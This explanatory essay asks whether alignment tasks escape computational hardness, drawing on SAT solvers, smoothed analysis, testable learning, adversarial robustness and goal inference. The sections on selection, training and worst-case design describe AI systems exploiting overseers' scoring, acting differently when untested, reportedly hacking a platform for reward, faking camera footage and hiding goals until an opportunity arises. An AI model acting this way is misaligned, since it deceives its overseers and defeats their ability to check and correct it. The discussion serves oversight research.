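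In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured how solving time grows with formula size, which competition results don't show. They studied bounded model checking, which checks whether a circuit can first go wrong at step K. The formula contains a copy of the circuit for each step, so it gets longer as K rises. They took 766 circuits from a hardware verification benchmark, generated formulas for K from 1 to 100, and fitted curves to the solving times. They then repeated the study with a solver that doesn't learn clauses.

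| Growth of solving time | Circuits, with clause learning | Circuits, without clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

The labels describe the curve that best fits the depths tested, so they may not hold at greater depths. The third premise seems to hold for most of these circuits. But about a fifth appear to become exponentially harder, and no obvious feature of their formulas distinguishes them from the easy ones. For one circuit, solving time grows exponentially when K is odd and linearly when K is even.

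### Structural explanations

One proposed explanation for why industrial formulas are easy is that they have small backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables such that, once they have values, a fast method can solve the rest of the formula. With a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver needs to try at most about a million assignments to those variables, even if the formula has millions of variables. However, Singh and colleagues report that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, whose size correlates only weakly with solving time.

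Another explanation is low treewidth, which means that the network of variables is close to a tree. An algorithm can solve such a formula piece by piece, keeping track only of the variables on the boundary between pieces. With treewidth w and n variables, this takes about 2ʷ × n steps. A circuit copied K times forms a chain whose width stops growing as K rises, so the time should grow linearly for all 766 circuits, and treewidth can't explain why 148 of them look exponential. It also doesn't explain the easy ones if the width is large. A circuit with 1,000 bits of memory can have 1,000 variables on each boundary, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps are infeasible, yet solvers often succeed on formulas with large treewidth.

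Industrial formulas also tend to have community structure, in which variables form clusters with few links between them. Researchers measure this by modularity, which is near 1 when the clusters are almost separate. Several studies found that formulas with higher modularity tend to be easier, but high modularity does not guarantee that a formula is easy. Zhang and colleagues found it in both the linear and the exponential circuits, and *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT is still NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. For example, a hundred separate copies of one hard formula have a modularity of at least 0.99 and are at least as hard as the original.

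The newest candidate explanation is the proofdoor, which Singh and colleagues introduced in March 2026. It splits an unsatisfiable formula into a sequence of chunks and summarizes the information the solver needs to keep after each one. They proved that a formula has a short resolution proof, which an idealized CDCL solver can find, if the summaries are small, each chunk is nearly a chain, and each clause in a summary depends on only a few clauses in the previous one. Their theorem covers formulas stating that a + b equals b + a in floating-point arithmetic, which have short proofs despite their large width.

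Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on their circuits. For linear circuits, the summaries usually stayed small and the solver usually derived them in order, while for most exponential circuits the summaries they computed grew exponentially. This explanation fit better than any other they tried, but the evidence from hard circuits is limited. With one method of computing summaries, they could check the order for only 4 exponential circuits, and the solver derived the summaries in order for 3 of them. With another method, it did so for 7 of 18. Most of the other checks ran out of time. Finding a small proofdoor is itself NP-hard, so a user can't quickly check for one before running the solver.

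Another experiment shuffled the order of the clauses in linear formulas and the order of the parts within each clause, and swapped true and false for about 1 percent of variables. These changes don't affect whether a formula is satisfiable, but they increased solving time by 738 percent on average. Industrial formulas are therefore easy partly because the way engineers write them happens to suit the solver.

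### Stability and noise

Perhaps real instances are easy because their best solutions are clearly better than the alternatives. In 2010 Yonatan Bilu and Nathan Linial called an instance stable if increasing any or all of its numbers by up to some fixed factor never changes its best solution. For example, choosing sites for a given number of hospitals so that towns are as close to them as possible is NP-hard in general, but later work found polynomial-time algorithms for instances that are stable when distances grow by up to a factor of two. Few real maps would meet this condition, since it implies that every town is more than twice as far from any other hospital as from its own.

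Smoothed analysis measures how long an algorithm takes when an adversary chooses the instance and random noise then changes it slightly, averaging over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced this approach in 2001 to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice for linear programming, the problem of maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The constraints define a region with flat sides, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. In practice the number of steps grows about linearly with the size of the problem, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it grows exponentially.

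*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) gives the original smoothed-analysis bound on the number of simplex steps as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, up to a constant factor, for d variables, n constraints and noise of standard deviation σ. Bach and Huiberts lowered the bound to σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4). With 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01, the first formula gives 10⁴²⁸ and the second about 90 million. In November 2026 OpenAI solved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. It found a linear programming algorithm that takes a polynomial number of arithmetic steps regardless of how many digits the data have, and it disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The disproof means that for some problems and starting corners, every version of the simplex method needs more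 than polynomially many steps. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also reports the disproof.

Smoothed analysis shows that small random changes to the data usually make the simplex method's bad instances easy, but real problems don't look like bad instances with noise added. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that fewer than 0.1 percent of the coefficients in most practical problems are nonzero, while the theory adds noise to all of them. If noise affects only the nonzero coefficients, the Klee–Minty problems still take exponentially many steps under one standard rule for choosing the next corner. The theory also gives better guarantees when there is more noise, whereas software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

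Real coefficients may also depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. In one benchmark problem, randomly changing the coefficients of a single constraint by 0.1 percent makes the original solution violate it by 150 percent on average. Bach and colleagues therefore base their analysis on how simplex software works. They prove that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average if the software uses common features such as scaling the data, tolerating tiny violations of the constraints and slightly perturbing the constraints' limits. Some of the randomness in their analysis therefore comes from the solver rather than the real-world problem.

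### Why simple instances need not be easy

Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that every algorithm's average running time under the universal distribution equals its worst-case running time, up to a constant factor. This distribution favours strings with short programs, and Levin's theory excludes it. The theorem undermines a looser argument for the third premise, that real instances are simple, with patterns and short descriptions, while hard instances look random.

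Their example is the sorting method Quicksort. A basic version takes about n log n steps to sort n items in random order, but about n² if they are already sorted. For a million items, that is about 20 million steps compared with a trillion. A random ordering is almost never sorted, but a sorted list such as the numbers from 1 to a million has a very short description, so the universal distribution gives sorted lists enough weight to raise the average to about n².

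The general proof uses the fact that every algorithm has a simple slow input at each length n. A program can find this input by running the algorithm on every input of length n and selecting the slowest, with ties going to the first. The proof then defines a second distribution that puts all of the probability for length n on that input. The universal distribution dominates every distribution whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including this one, so it gives the slow input at least 1/c of the probability for its length. The average time is therefore at least 1/c of the worst-case time. The constant c is about 2ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of a program that describes the second distribution.

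Some of the slowest inputs are therefore simple, so being simple doesn't make an instance easy. But the theorem doesn't show that real instances are hard. If L is 1,000 and the worst case takes 2ⁿ steps, the bound is trivial until n exceeds 1,000. Also, an algorithm that is fast on average under the universal distribution is fast under every computable distribution, but the converse can fail, because a real source of instances may give the slow inputs no probability.

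Another reply is that nothing can draw instances from the universal distribution. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) calls the theorem "stunning" but says that, unfortunately, no program can compute the distribution. The program that finds the slow input may also have to run the algorithm on all 2ⁿ inputs of length n, and the universal distribution ignores the time this takes. Li and Vitányi argued that the distribution is still the best guide when nothing else is known, because an instance from any computable source probably has a similar probability under the source's distribution and the universal one. However, the two probabilities can again differ by a factor of about 2ᴸ, where L is the length of the source's program.

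The obvious fix is to count only programs that print their string in polynomial time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes such distributions, and a problem is easy on average under them exactly when it is easy on average under every samplable distribution. Average and worst-case times then no longer have to match, because the slow inputs may take too long to find. The computability objection therefore succeeds against the theorem, but it leaves open whether any fast process generates hard instances. That question separates Heuristica from the three worlds below it in the table.

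A short program can often generate instances that are hard for a particular solver. For example, a few lines of code can print the pigeonhole formula for any number of holes, and a plain CDCL solver takes exponential time on these formulas. The winner of the 2026 SAT Competition first runs a tool that exploits symmetry, which can make them easy, but Li and Vitányi's theorem also applies to that solver.

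### Which instances people pose

People also choose which instances to pose and report, so solvers' success rates are hard to interpret. Entrants in the SAT Competition contribute formulas, and the organizers use up to 20 from each entrant. In 2025, the organizers listed the answer as unknown for only 62 of the 400 formulas.

Selection can also reduce the share of easy instances. The organizers of the 2026 competition in pseudo-Boolean solving, a relative of SAT with weighted constraints, limited the number of easy instances because solvers had finished many very quickly the year before. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* adds that "easy" is difficult to define because an instance is easy only for a particular solver. The 82 percent that the 2025 winner solved is therefore not an estimate of the share of real formulas that are easy.

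Users also replace hard instances with easier ones. An engineer whose formula takes too long to solve can check fewer steps, split up the circuit or ask a weaker question. The version the solver can handle is more likely to end up in a paper or a benchmark collection. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 questions turn out too hard, and engineers replace 350 of them with easier ones that solvers can answer. Solvers then succeed on 950 of the 1,000 recorded questions, although they could answer only 600 of the original ones.

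An engineer can replace a hard question with an easier one if the easier one serves the same purpose. An overseer often can't, because the AI system determines which answer the overseer has to judge. Solvers' success on the formulas people give them is therefore weaker evidence about oversight, even before accounting for instances shaped by optimization.

### Algorithms that check their own assumptions

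A SAT user doesn't need to know in advance whether a formula is easy, because the solver either returns a solution or a proof that none exists, or visibly runs out of time. A learning algorithm always returns a predictor, so the user may not notice if the data violate the assumption behind its guarantee. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) proposes pairing each learner with a tester. If the data satisfy the assumption, the tester probably accepts. Whatever the data, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner then misses its guarantee. The pair resembles an errorless scheme that can answer "don't know", but it rejects a whole data set rather than a single instance.

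The main example is the halfspace, a rule that answers "yes" when a weighted sum of n measurements exceeds a threshold. When an adversary has corrupted some of the labels, finding a nearly optimal halfspace seems to take exponential time in general. If the measurements follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, a known method takes about n^(1/ε²) steps to come within ε of the best possible error rate. No finite number of examples can establish that data are Gaussian, but the method works as long as simple polynomials approximate every halfspace well. To check this, a tester compares the averages of products of a few measurements with their Gaussian values. If they match, the approximation holds. The first version of the combined tester and learner took about n^(1/ε⁴) steps, and a follow-up reduced this to about n^(1/ε²), so testing adds little to the running time.

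Later work tests other assumptions. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with learners that are trained on one distribution and used on another. One of its testers can accept a broad family of new distributions, including the Gaussian, even if they differ from the training distribution. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) studies the simpler task of deciding whether any halfspace fits the labels. Its algorithm can accept, reject or output "Tantrum", which means that the data don't match its assumptions. If it accepts or rejects, the answer is probably right whatever the distribution. For n measurements, it needs about n^(2/3) labels, compared with about n for algorithms that assume nothing about the distribution and a fixed number for algorithms that assume Gaussian data without checking. With a million measurements, that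 is roughly 10,000 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants.

They also found that a very small change can break an assumption. An algorithm that has to use random examples can work with about √n of them if the data are standard Gaussian, but it needs at least about n^(2/3) if the Gaussian data may spread slightly more in some directions than in others.

Some assumptions take far more computation to test than to use. For functions of n bits that never switch from "yes" to "no" when a bit changes from 0 to 1, a known learner takes about 2^√n steps if the inputs are uniformly random. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner pair for this task needs time exponential in n. With n = 400, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, the learner alone takes about a million steps and the pair needs about 2⁴⁰⁰.

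*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel and Klivans, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which every label is a fair coin flip. Learning is then trivial, because every rule performs at chance. But before accepting, a tester has to rule out that some halfspace predicts the labels better than chance, and the paper shows that this takes more than polynomial time.

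## Instances chosen by an optimizer or an adversary

The avoidance claim's second premise, that real alignment work draws its instances from natural distributions, suggests a fixed source, like the engineers who supply formulas to SAT solvers. An overseer's instances are the outputs of an AI system, and they change whenever training changes the system or someone selects among its answers. If the change favours outputs that the overseer misjudges, the overseer may fail more often, even if it rarely failed on earlier outputs.

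### How far selection can raise a failure rate

Suppose a checker fails with probability β on instances drawn from an old distribution, and a new distribution gives no instance more than M times its old probability. The second assumption is the domination condition from Levin's theory, with factor M. The checker's failure rate on the new distribution is then at most M × β, because each instance on which it fails is at most M times as likely as before.

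Picking the best of N samples is a simple case. A program draws N answers independently from the old distribution and keeps one of them, by any rule. It can keep an answer only if it has drawn it, and an answer with probability p is drawn at least once with probability at most N × p. This bound holds for every answer, so M = N.

Best-of-n selection can raise a checker's failure rate by at most a factor of n. If the checker fails on one in a million answers, it fails at most once in a thousand after best-of-1,000 selection. After best-of-a-million selection, the bound is 100 percent and so provides no guarantee. Selection that picks a failure whenever the samples include one comes close to these limits. It picks a failure 63 percent of the time from a million samples and 99.3 percent of the time from five million.

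The bound is pessimistic when selection is unrelated to the checker's errors. Someone who keeps the shortest of 1,000 answers still faces a failure rate of one in a million if length is unrelated to the errors. If errors are twice as common among the very shortest answers, the rate roughly doubles, which is far less than the thousandfold increase the bound allows.

Selection by the checker itself is harder to dismiss as unrelated to its mistakes. Suppose a user generates answers until the checker accepts one, and the checker accepts every good answer but also accepts a bad one about once per million samples. If 30 percent of samples are good, about three in a million accepted answers are bad. If the task is so hard that only one sample in 100,000 is good, the checker still accepts bad answers at about the same rate, but it now accepts only ten good answers for every bad one, so about one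 accepted answer in 11 is bad.

A designer can also limit M deliberately. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random among the good-enough actions in a trusted distribution instead of taking the best one it can find. If "good enough" means the top 1 percent, M is 100, and a disaster rate of one in a million rises to at most one in 10,000. The paper compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might leave only bad apples to choose from. The problems it lists include that someone has to supply the trusted distribution, and that accepting more risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

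### Training against an overseer's score

Training can raise M much further than sampling can. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If training makes each of 1,000 tokens 5 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely, or about 10²¹. With an M of that size, the bound is useless for any failure rate people could measure. The checker may still do well, because training might mostly favour good answers, but a low failure rate before training no longer guarantees this.

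Training favours whatever scores well. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that training on human ratings will "select for places where humans systematically overlook problems", even when the model isn't very capable. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Raters give a higher score to an answer whose flaw they miss than to one whose flaw they notice, so training makes answers with overlooked flaws more common.

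*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with best-of-N selection. Language models generated N answers to each question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A reward model, which estimates the quality of answers, then picked the one it rated highest. As N grew, the accuracy of the chosen answers first improved and then declined, even though their estimated quality was high.

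They also proved a limit on every method that samples answers and selects among them using an imperfect reward model. The limit depends on coverage, C, which is the average, over a better policy's answers, of how many times likelier each answer is under that policy than under the original model. C is never larger than M. If the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's answers is ε², there are cases where any such method falls short of the better policy by at least ¼√(Cε²). For example, if quality runs from 0 to 1, the typical error on the original model's answers is 0.01 and C is 1,000, the shortfall in such a case is at least about 0.08. The bound assumes worst-case errors, so a given reward model may do better. Huang and colleagues also designed a selection method that stops favouring answers with higher estimated quality beyond a certain point, and its accuracy didn't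 decline as N grew.

Developers can measure the failure rate again after training. If auditors examine 3,000 random answers from the trained system and find no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. This holds only if the auditors can recognize failures and the system behaves the same way when nobody is auditing it. A system that can tell when it is being tested might produce outputs in ordinary use that it never produces in tests. Those outputs have probability zero under the test distribution, so no finite M covers them, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

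In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* described the absence of very significant scheming or collusion as perhaps the best news in AI safety, because it let developers use models to monitor other models. The post added that if models became schemers, their awareness of their situation would make it hard even to measure their alignment.

A system can exploit the way it is scored even if it isn't a schemer. In 2026, for example, an AI model tried to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward. If a system knows how a checker scores answers, it can choose answers that the checker scores wrongly, and the true failure rate may then approach the M-fold bound.

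### Designing for the worst case

When nobody can put a useful limit on M, researchers can instead look for methods that work on every instance. Christiano (2021) argues for this approach to alignment in *My research methodology*. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. He wants a training method that is competitive with less careful methods and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with such an AI. He alternates between proposing a method and looking for a story in which it fails.

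One of Christiano's stories concerns an AI that predicts what its cameras will record and picks the plan whose predicted video human raters like best. The AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans involve secretly taking control of the cameras and feeding them convincing fake footage. This footage can look better than any real outcome, so the AI picks one of those plans. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but was far from certain. The story only had to be plausible for him to look for a method that avoids it.

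Christiano expected this worst-case approach to be faster than studying what methods do in practice, because finding one failure story is often easier than characterizing a method's behaviour. Researchers can also work with simple, extreme examples, since a worst-case method has to handle those too. A method that survives has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he favoured doing theoretical and empirical work in parallel.

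Worst-case design can discard methods that would have worked, because it rejects a method that fails in one plausible but very rare situation along with a method that fails every day. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that designers will always overlook some circumstances, so for any method it seems possible to tell a story in which the AI misbehaves in one of them. He liked the general approach but doubted that he could reproduce Christiano's judgement about which stories should count.

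Christiano agreed that this takes discretion. He adds detail to a story until it contradicts itself or something he knows about the world, or until he is convinced that it could happen. In one story, an AI modelled the world atom by atom. He found this inconsistent because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He found no such contradiction in a revised story, in which the AI's model was simpler but still alien to humans.

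Another commenter thought the field was far too reluctant to rule out failures by making assumptions about the world. For example, a designer might assume that an AI's predictions are very unlikely to be wrong in one specific, disastrous way, and support the assumption with simulations and experiments. Christiano's procedure allows added assumptions, but mainly when every known method looks doomed. A third commenter compared AI systems to bridges. Most physically possible bridges would collapse, yet anyone could make money betting that newly finished ones will stand, because engineers don't choose designs at random. The reply was that somebody has to be able to sketch a bridge that would stand, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for alignment.

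Whether worst-case design is too strict depends largely on what selects the instances. If the selection does not depend on whether the system fails, a failure with probability one in a trillion hardly matters. If something capable is searching for failures, their rarity offers much less protection. Training falls between these cases because it searches for high scores rather than for harm. If half of the equally high-scoring networks it could produce are safe, it may well produce a safe one. But an unsafe network, once trained, might search for the overseer's mistakes.

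*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes a similar distinction between a model and its data. Training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized nature's parameters that way. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the data from samples, but not to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. This avoids making worst-case assumptions about everything, but it would not protect against deliberate corruption of the data.

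### When robust learning takes too much computation

An adversary can also alter natural instances instead of selecting among them. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier err, such as an image whose pixel values differ too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image may have almost no probability under the natural distribution, so the M-fold bound again gives no protection. For nearly all natural inputs, a robust classifier still gives the right answer after any change up to a certain size.

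Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why every known classifier was vulnerable to adversarial examples. At the time, the best defence for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, classified fewer than half of the images correctly when an attacker could change them very slightly. Ordinary classifiers got more than 95 percent right without an attack. The paper considers four explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

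Their results count against the second explanation and show that the third is possible. If a finite list of candidates includes a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the best fails on 1 percent of inputs, and the user will accept 2 percent. Then about 14,000 examples are enough, up to a constant factor. But the procedure has to compare all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, which no computer can do.

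For the third explanation, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which each input is a list of d numbers. The two classes are well separated along a few hidden directions, but otherwise they look like the same Gaussian noise, and even along the hidden directions many of their simple averages match those of the noise. A classifier that uses the hidden directions can withstand large changes to its input. A linear rule that also separates the classes is easy to learn, but small changes to the input defeat it. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any statistical-query algorithm, which works from averages instead of individual examples, needs exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that withstands even small changes.

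The proof doesn't assume P ≠ NP or the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis doesn't affect it. It leaves open whether another kind of algorithm could succeed. Bubeck and colleagues thought this unlikely because, when they wrote, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms involved linear equations over finite number systems, such as parities, and their task uses real numbers. The recent counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture are a reason for caution about this argument, since they also use algebra to detect structure that simple statistics miss.

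Their result is also an exception to the first premise of the avoidance claim, that the known barriers are worst-case results. The learner's examples come from a fixed distribution, and the difficulty doesn't depend on rare ones. But the distribution is artificial, and the proof doesn't establish that photographs or an AI system's answers hide their classes in this way.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) distinguishes tasks that have no efficient robust classifier from tasks that have one which is hard to learn. It shows how to construct one-way functions from tasks of the second kind if a single way of altering inputs works against every learning algorithm. In that case, a failure to learn robustly would at least provide the basis for cryptography.

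*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) shows that hardness can also help the defender. It constructs a classifier that attackers with limited computing power rarely fool, although attackers with unlimited power fool it much more often. It also proves that this kind of protection requires hard problems in NP, so it would disappear in Algorithmica, the world where P = NP. The protection suits a defender whose attackers have little computing power, whereas an overseer usually judges a system stronger than itself.

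Standard cryptographic assumptions also imply that efficient filters can't always separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. They imply, too, that efficient inspection can't always detect a flaw someone deliberately hid in a finished network, which is why ARC wants to monitor networks while they train.

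## Inferring goals from behaviour

Of the three alignment tasks, goal inference seems the most plausible case for the avoidance claim, that real work rarely meets hard instances. People infer one another's goals all day, usually within seconds, and most of the people they watch have no reason to hide what they want. But the general problem is NP-hard, and sometimes an agent's behaviour fits more than one goal, so an observer couldn't identify the right one from behaviour alone even with unlimited computation.

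### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible in an environment where the reward for each state is given. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring those rewards from a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterizing all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

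For example, suppose there are two rooms, and at each step a robot can stay where it is or switch rooms. Its policy is to go to room 2 and stay there. Each step in room 1 earns r₁ and each step in room 2 earns r₂, and a reward counts for 10 percent less with every step of delay. Staying in room 2 forever is worth r₂ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₂ + …, or 10r₂. Starting in room 1 and then moving to room 2 is worth r₁ + 9r₂. The policy is optimal if being in room 2 is worth at least as much as being in room 1, which is true exactly when r₂ ≥ r₁.

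The same reasoning works in any finite environment. Let R be the list of rewards, γ the discount factor (0.9 in the example), P the table of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and Pₐ the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The policy is optimal if and only if

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of each state, so the condition means that no other action leads to better states on average. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it step by step. The inequalities are linear in the rewards, so an environment with 1,000 states and five actions gives 4,000 of them, which linear programming software can solve quickly. Many rewards satisfy them, including zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the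 alternatives by a wide margin.

People make mistakes, so a method that assumes optimal behaviour can reject the right goal because of one wrong turn. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, instead give each goal a probability, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

To calculate the first factor on the right, they assume the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal after that action. A larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose going around a wall, instead of through a gap in it, makes the trip to A two steps shorter and the trip to B two steps longer. With β = 2, an agent heading for A goes around 98 percent of the time, and an agent heading for B does so 2 percent of the time. If the goals were equally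 likely beforehand, an observer who sees the agent go around should consider A about 55 times as likely as B.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of dots moving through mazes with three possible goals, and asked how likely each goal was. The best-fitting model used β = 2 and allowed the agent to switch goals on the way. It closely matched the average ratings, including people's inference that a dot moving past a gap probably isn't heading for the goal behind it.

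### Where the hardness enters

Inferring goals from behaviour can be hard partly because checking even one candidate goal can require planning. Planning is easy in a maze of 17 by 9 squares, where a program can list every state, but a box with 1,100 cells that can each hold any of ten kinds of block has 10¹¹⁰⁰ arrangements. When compact rules describe an environment like the box, finding an optimal plan can be NP-hard or worse, and the observer may have to find one for every candidate goal.

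The number of candidates is a separate source of difficulty. An agent can have several goals at once, and 30 possible goals give about a billion combinations. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues describe a version of Baker and colleagues' model in which the observer looks for the most probable combination. The observer doesn't have to plan, because the input includes the probability of each action given the goals that influence it, but the problem is still NP-hard.

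We can show this by translating a 3SAT formula into a goal-inference problem. Each variable becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks, and each clause becomes a button that the agent presses if and only if its goals make the clause true. If the agent presses every button, any combination of goals that explains this behaviour satisfies the formula. Even finding a fairly probable combination requires solving the formula, because combinations that don't satisfy it have probability zero. Approximate Bayesian inference is therefore NP-hard too.

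Few real agents behave like this one. People infer goals quickly, and cognitive scientists have used this as evidence about which instances people meet. If the general problem is intractable, those instances probably satisfy some restriction that makes them easy. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) looks for such restrictions. The problem becomes easy when there are few goals with few options each. Five goals with four options each allow 1,024 combinations, which an observer can check however long the record is, while 30 such goals allow about 10¹⁸. It also helps if the best explanation is highly probable, because a search can then discard any partial combination that is already less probable than that explanation, provided that it can compute the probabilities quickly.

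Limiting the number of actions the observer sees may not help, since Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, report no known benefit from it. They were testing the idea that shared culture makes people easier to read. The known tractability result requires limits on both the number of goals people pursue at once and the number of options for each goal. Habits and rituals might limit the number of goals, but they knew of no cultural mechanism that limits the options for each one.

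### When behaviour doesn't determine the goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a limit that more computing power can't remove. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. It assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so the observer can predict every action and only has to work out which reward and planner produced the policy.

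Any reward is consistent with the observed behaviour, because some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) would produce that behaviour from it. Suppose a woman always orders tea. She may like tea and choose what she likes, dislike tea and choose what she dislikes, or have no preference and order tea by reflex. She orders tea in all three cases, but a friend who wants to buy her a drink should choose tea in the first, something else in the second, and anything in the third.

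Ng and Russell's problem is also ambiguous, but the observer assumes that the agent acts optimally, so watching it in enough different environments narrows down the possible rewards until they differ only in harmless ways, such as their units. Without an assumption about the planner, more observation doesn't help.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the planner. All three explanations of the tea orders are close to the minimum, because each adds only a few lines of code to a description of the orders themselves. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds very little code, so any sensible account of what a person wants is about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite. They also argue that the sensible account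 is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. They argue this informally rather than prove it, but the sign reversal alone prevents simplicity from identifying the goal.

People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually take the more efficient route to their goals. Under that assumption, an observer would expect agents with opposite goals to behave in opposite ways. However, a wrong assumption can mislead even an observer with unlimited data. For example, an observer who treats every mistake as random will think that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit wants to smoke.

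This limit would remain even if P equalled NP. The claim that real alignment problems avoid hard instances is about the difficulty of solving them, so it doesn't help when the data are consistent with opposite goals.

### A goal behind a one-way function

Behaviour can also determine a goal that an observer can't feasibly compute. Suppose an agent picks a random 256-bit string x, and its only goal is for someone to enter x on a certain keypad. The agent can't reach the keypad while the observer is watching. It only writes y = f(x) on a wall, where f is a one-way function, so that it can later prove it chose x in advance. If f never gives two strings the same output, exactly one goal fits the observed behaviour. The observer can check any candidate by computing f once, but finding the right one requires recovering a random x from f(x).

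If one-way functions exist, this problem is average-case hard for strings of growing length, so it is another exception to the premise that the known barriers are worst-case results. The observer has enough evidence, since the right goal has probability 1 given y, but can't compute which goal that is.

However, the example only works until the agent reaches the keypad and enters x, which reveals the goal to anyone watching. To stay hidden, a goal has to matter later but affect present behaviour only through a function that scrambles it. Ordinary goals affect behaviour much more directly. People walk towards what they want and pay for it. According to research that Baker and colleagues cite, even six-month-old infants treat simple human movements as directed at goals, and expect the person to keep using the most efficient means when the surroundings change. These findings suggest that everyday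 instances are easy for observers with human assumptions, although quick agreement about a goal doesn't prove that the observers have inferred it correctly.

An AI system could conceal its goal without a one-way function by acting exactly as a system with an acceptable goal would until it had an opportunity to do otherwise. To tell the two apart before then, an observer would need other evidence, such as the system's internals.

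### What purchases reveal

Economists usually assume that consumers buy the combination of goods they value most among those they can afford. Finding that combination is hard in the worst case, so an observer who inferred a consumer's goal by repeating the calculation for each candidate goal would face hard problems too. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) prove that if any utility function explains a record of purchases, then so does one that a consumer can maximize in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is polynomial however many digits the prices have. A record of purchases therefore can never show that the consumer solved a hard problem, and an observer who considers only goals that are easy to pursue can still explain every record that some utility function explains.

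The theorem guarantees that some goal fits the record, but that goal may not be the consumer's real one. The two goals could lead to different purchases when prices change.

The result also doesn't extend to every kind of choice. Galambos (2019), in *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory*, shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether players' observed choices in games fit Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. When several agents respond to one another, even testing whether any set of goals explains their choices can be hard in the worst case.

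### Helping a builder without seeing the plan

An assistant that infers a person's goal also has to act before it is certain. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first. The assistant has to plan over everything it might learn and do, and researchers consider exact planning of this kind intractable. Earlier experiments mostly involved about ten possible goals or fewer.

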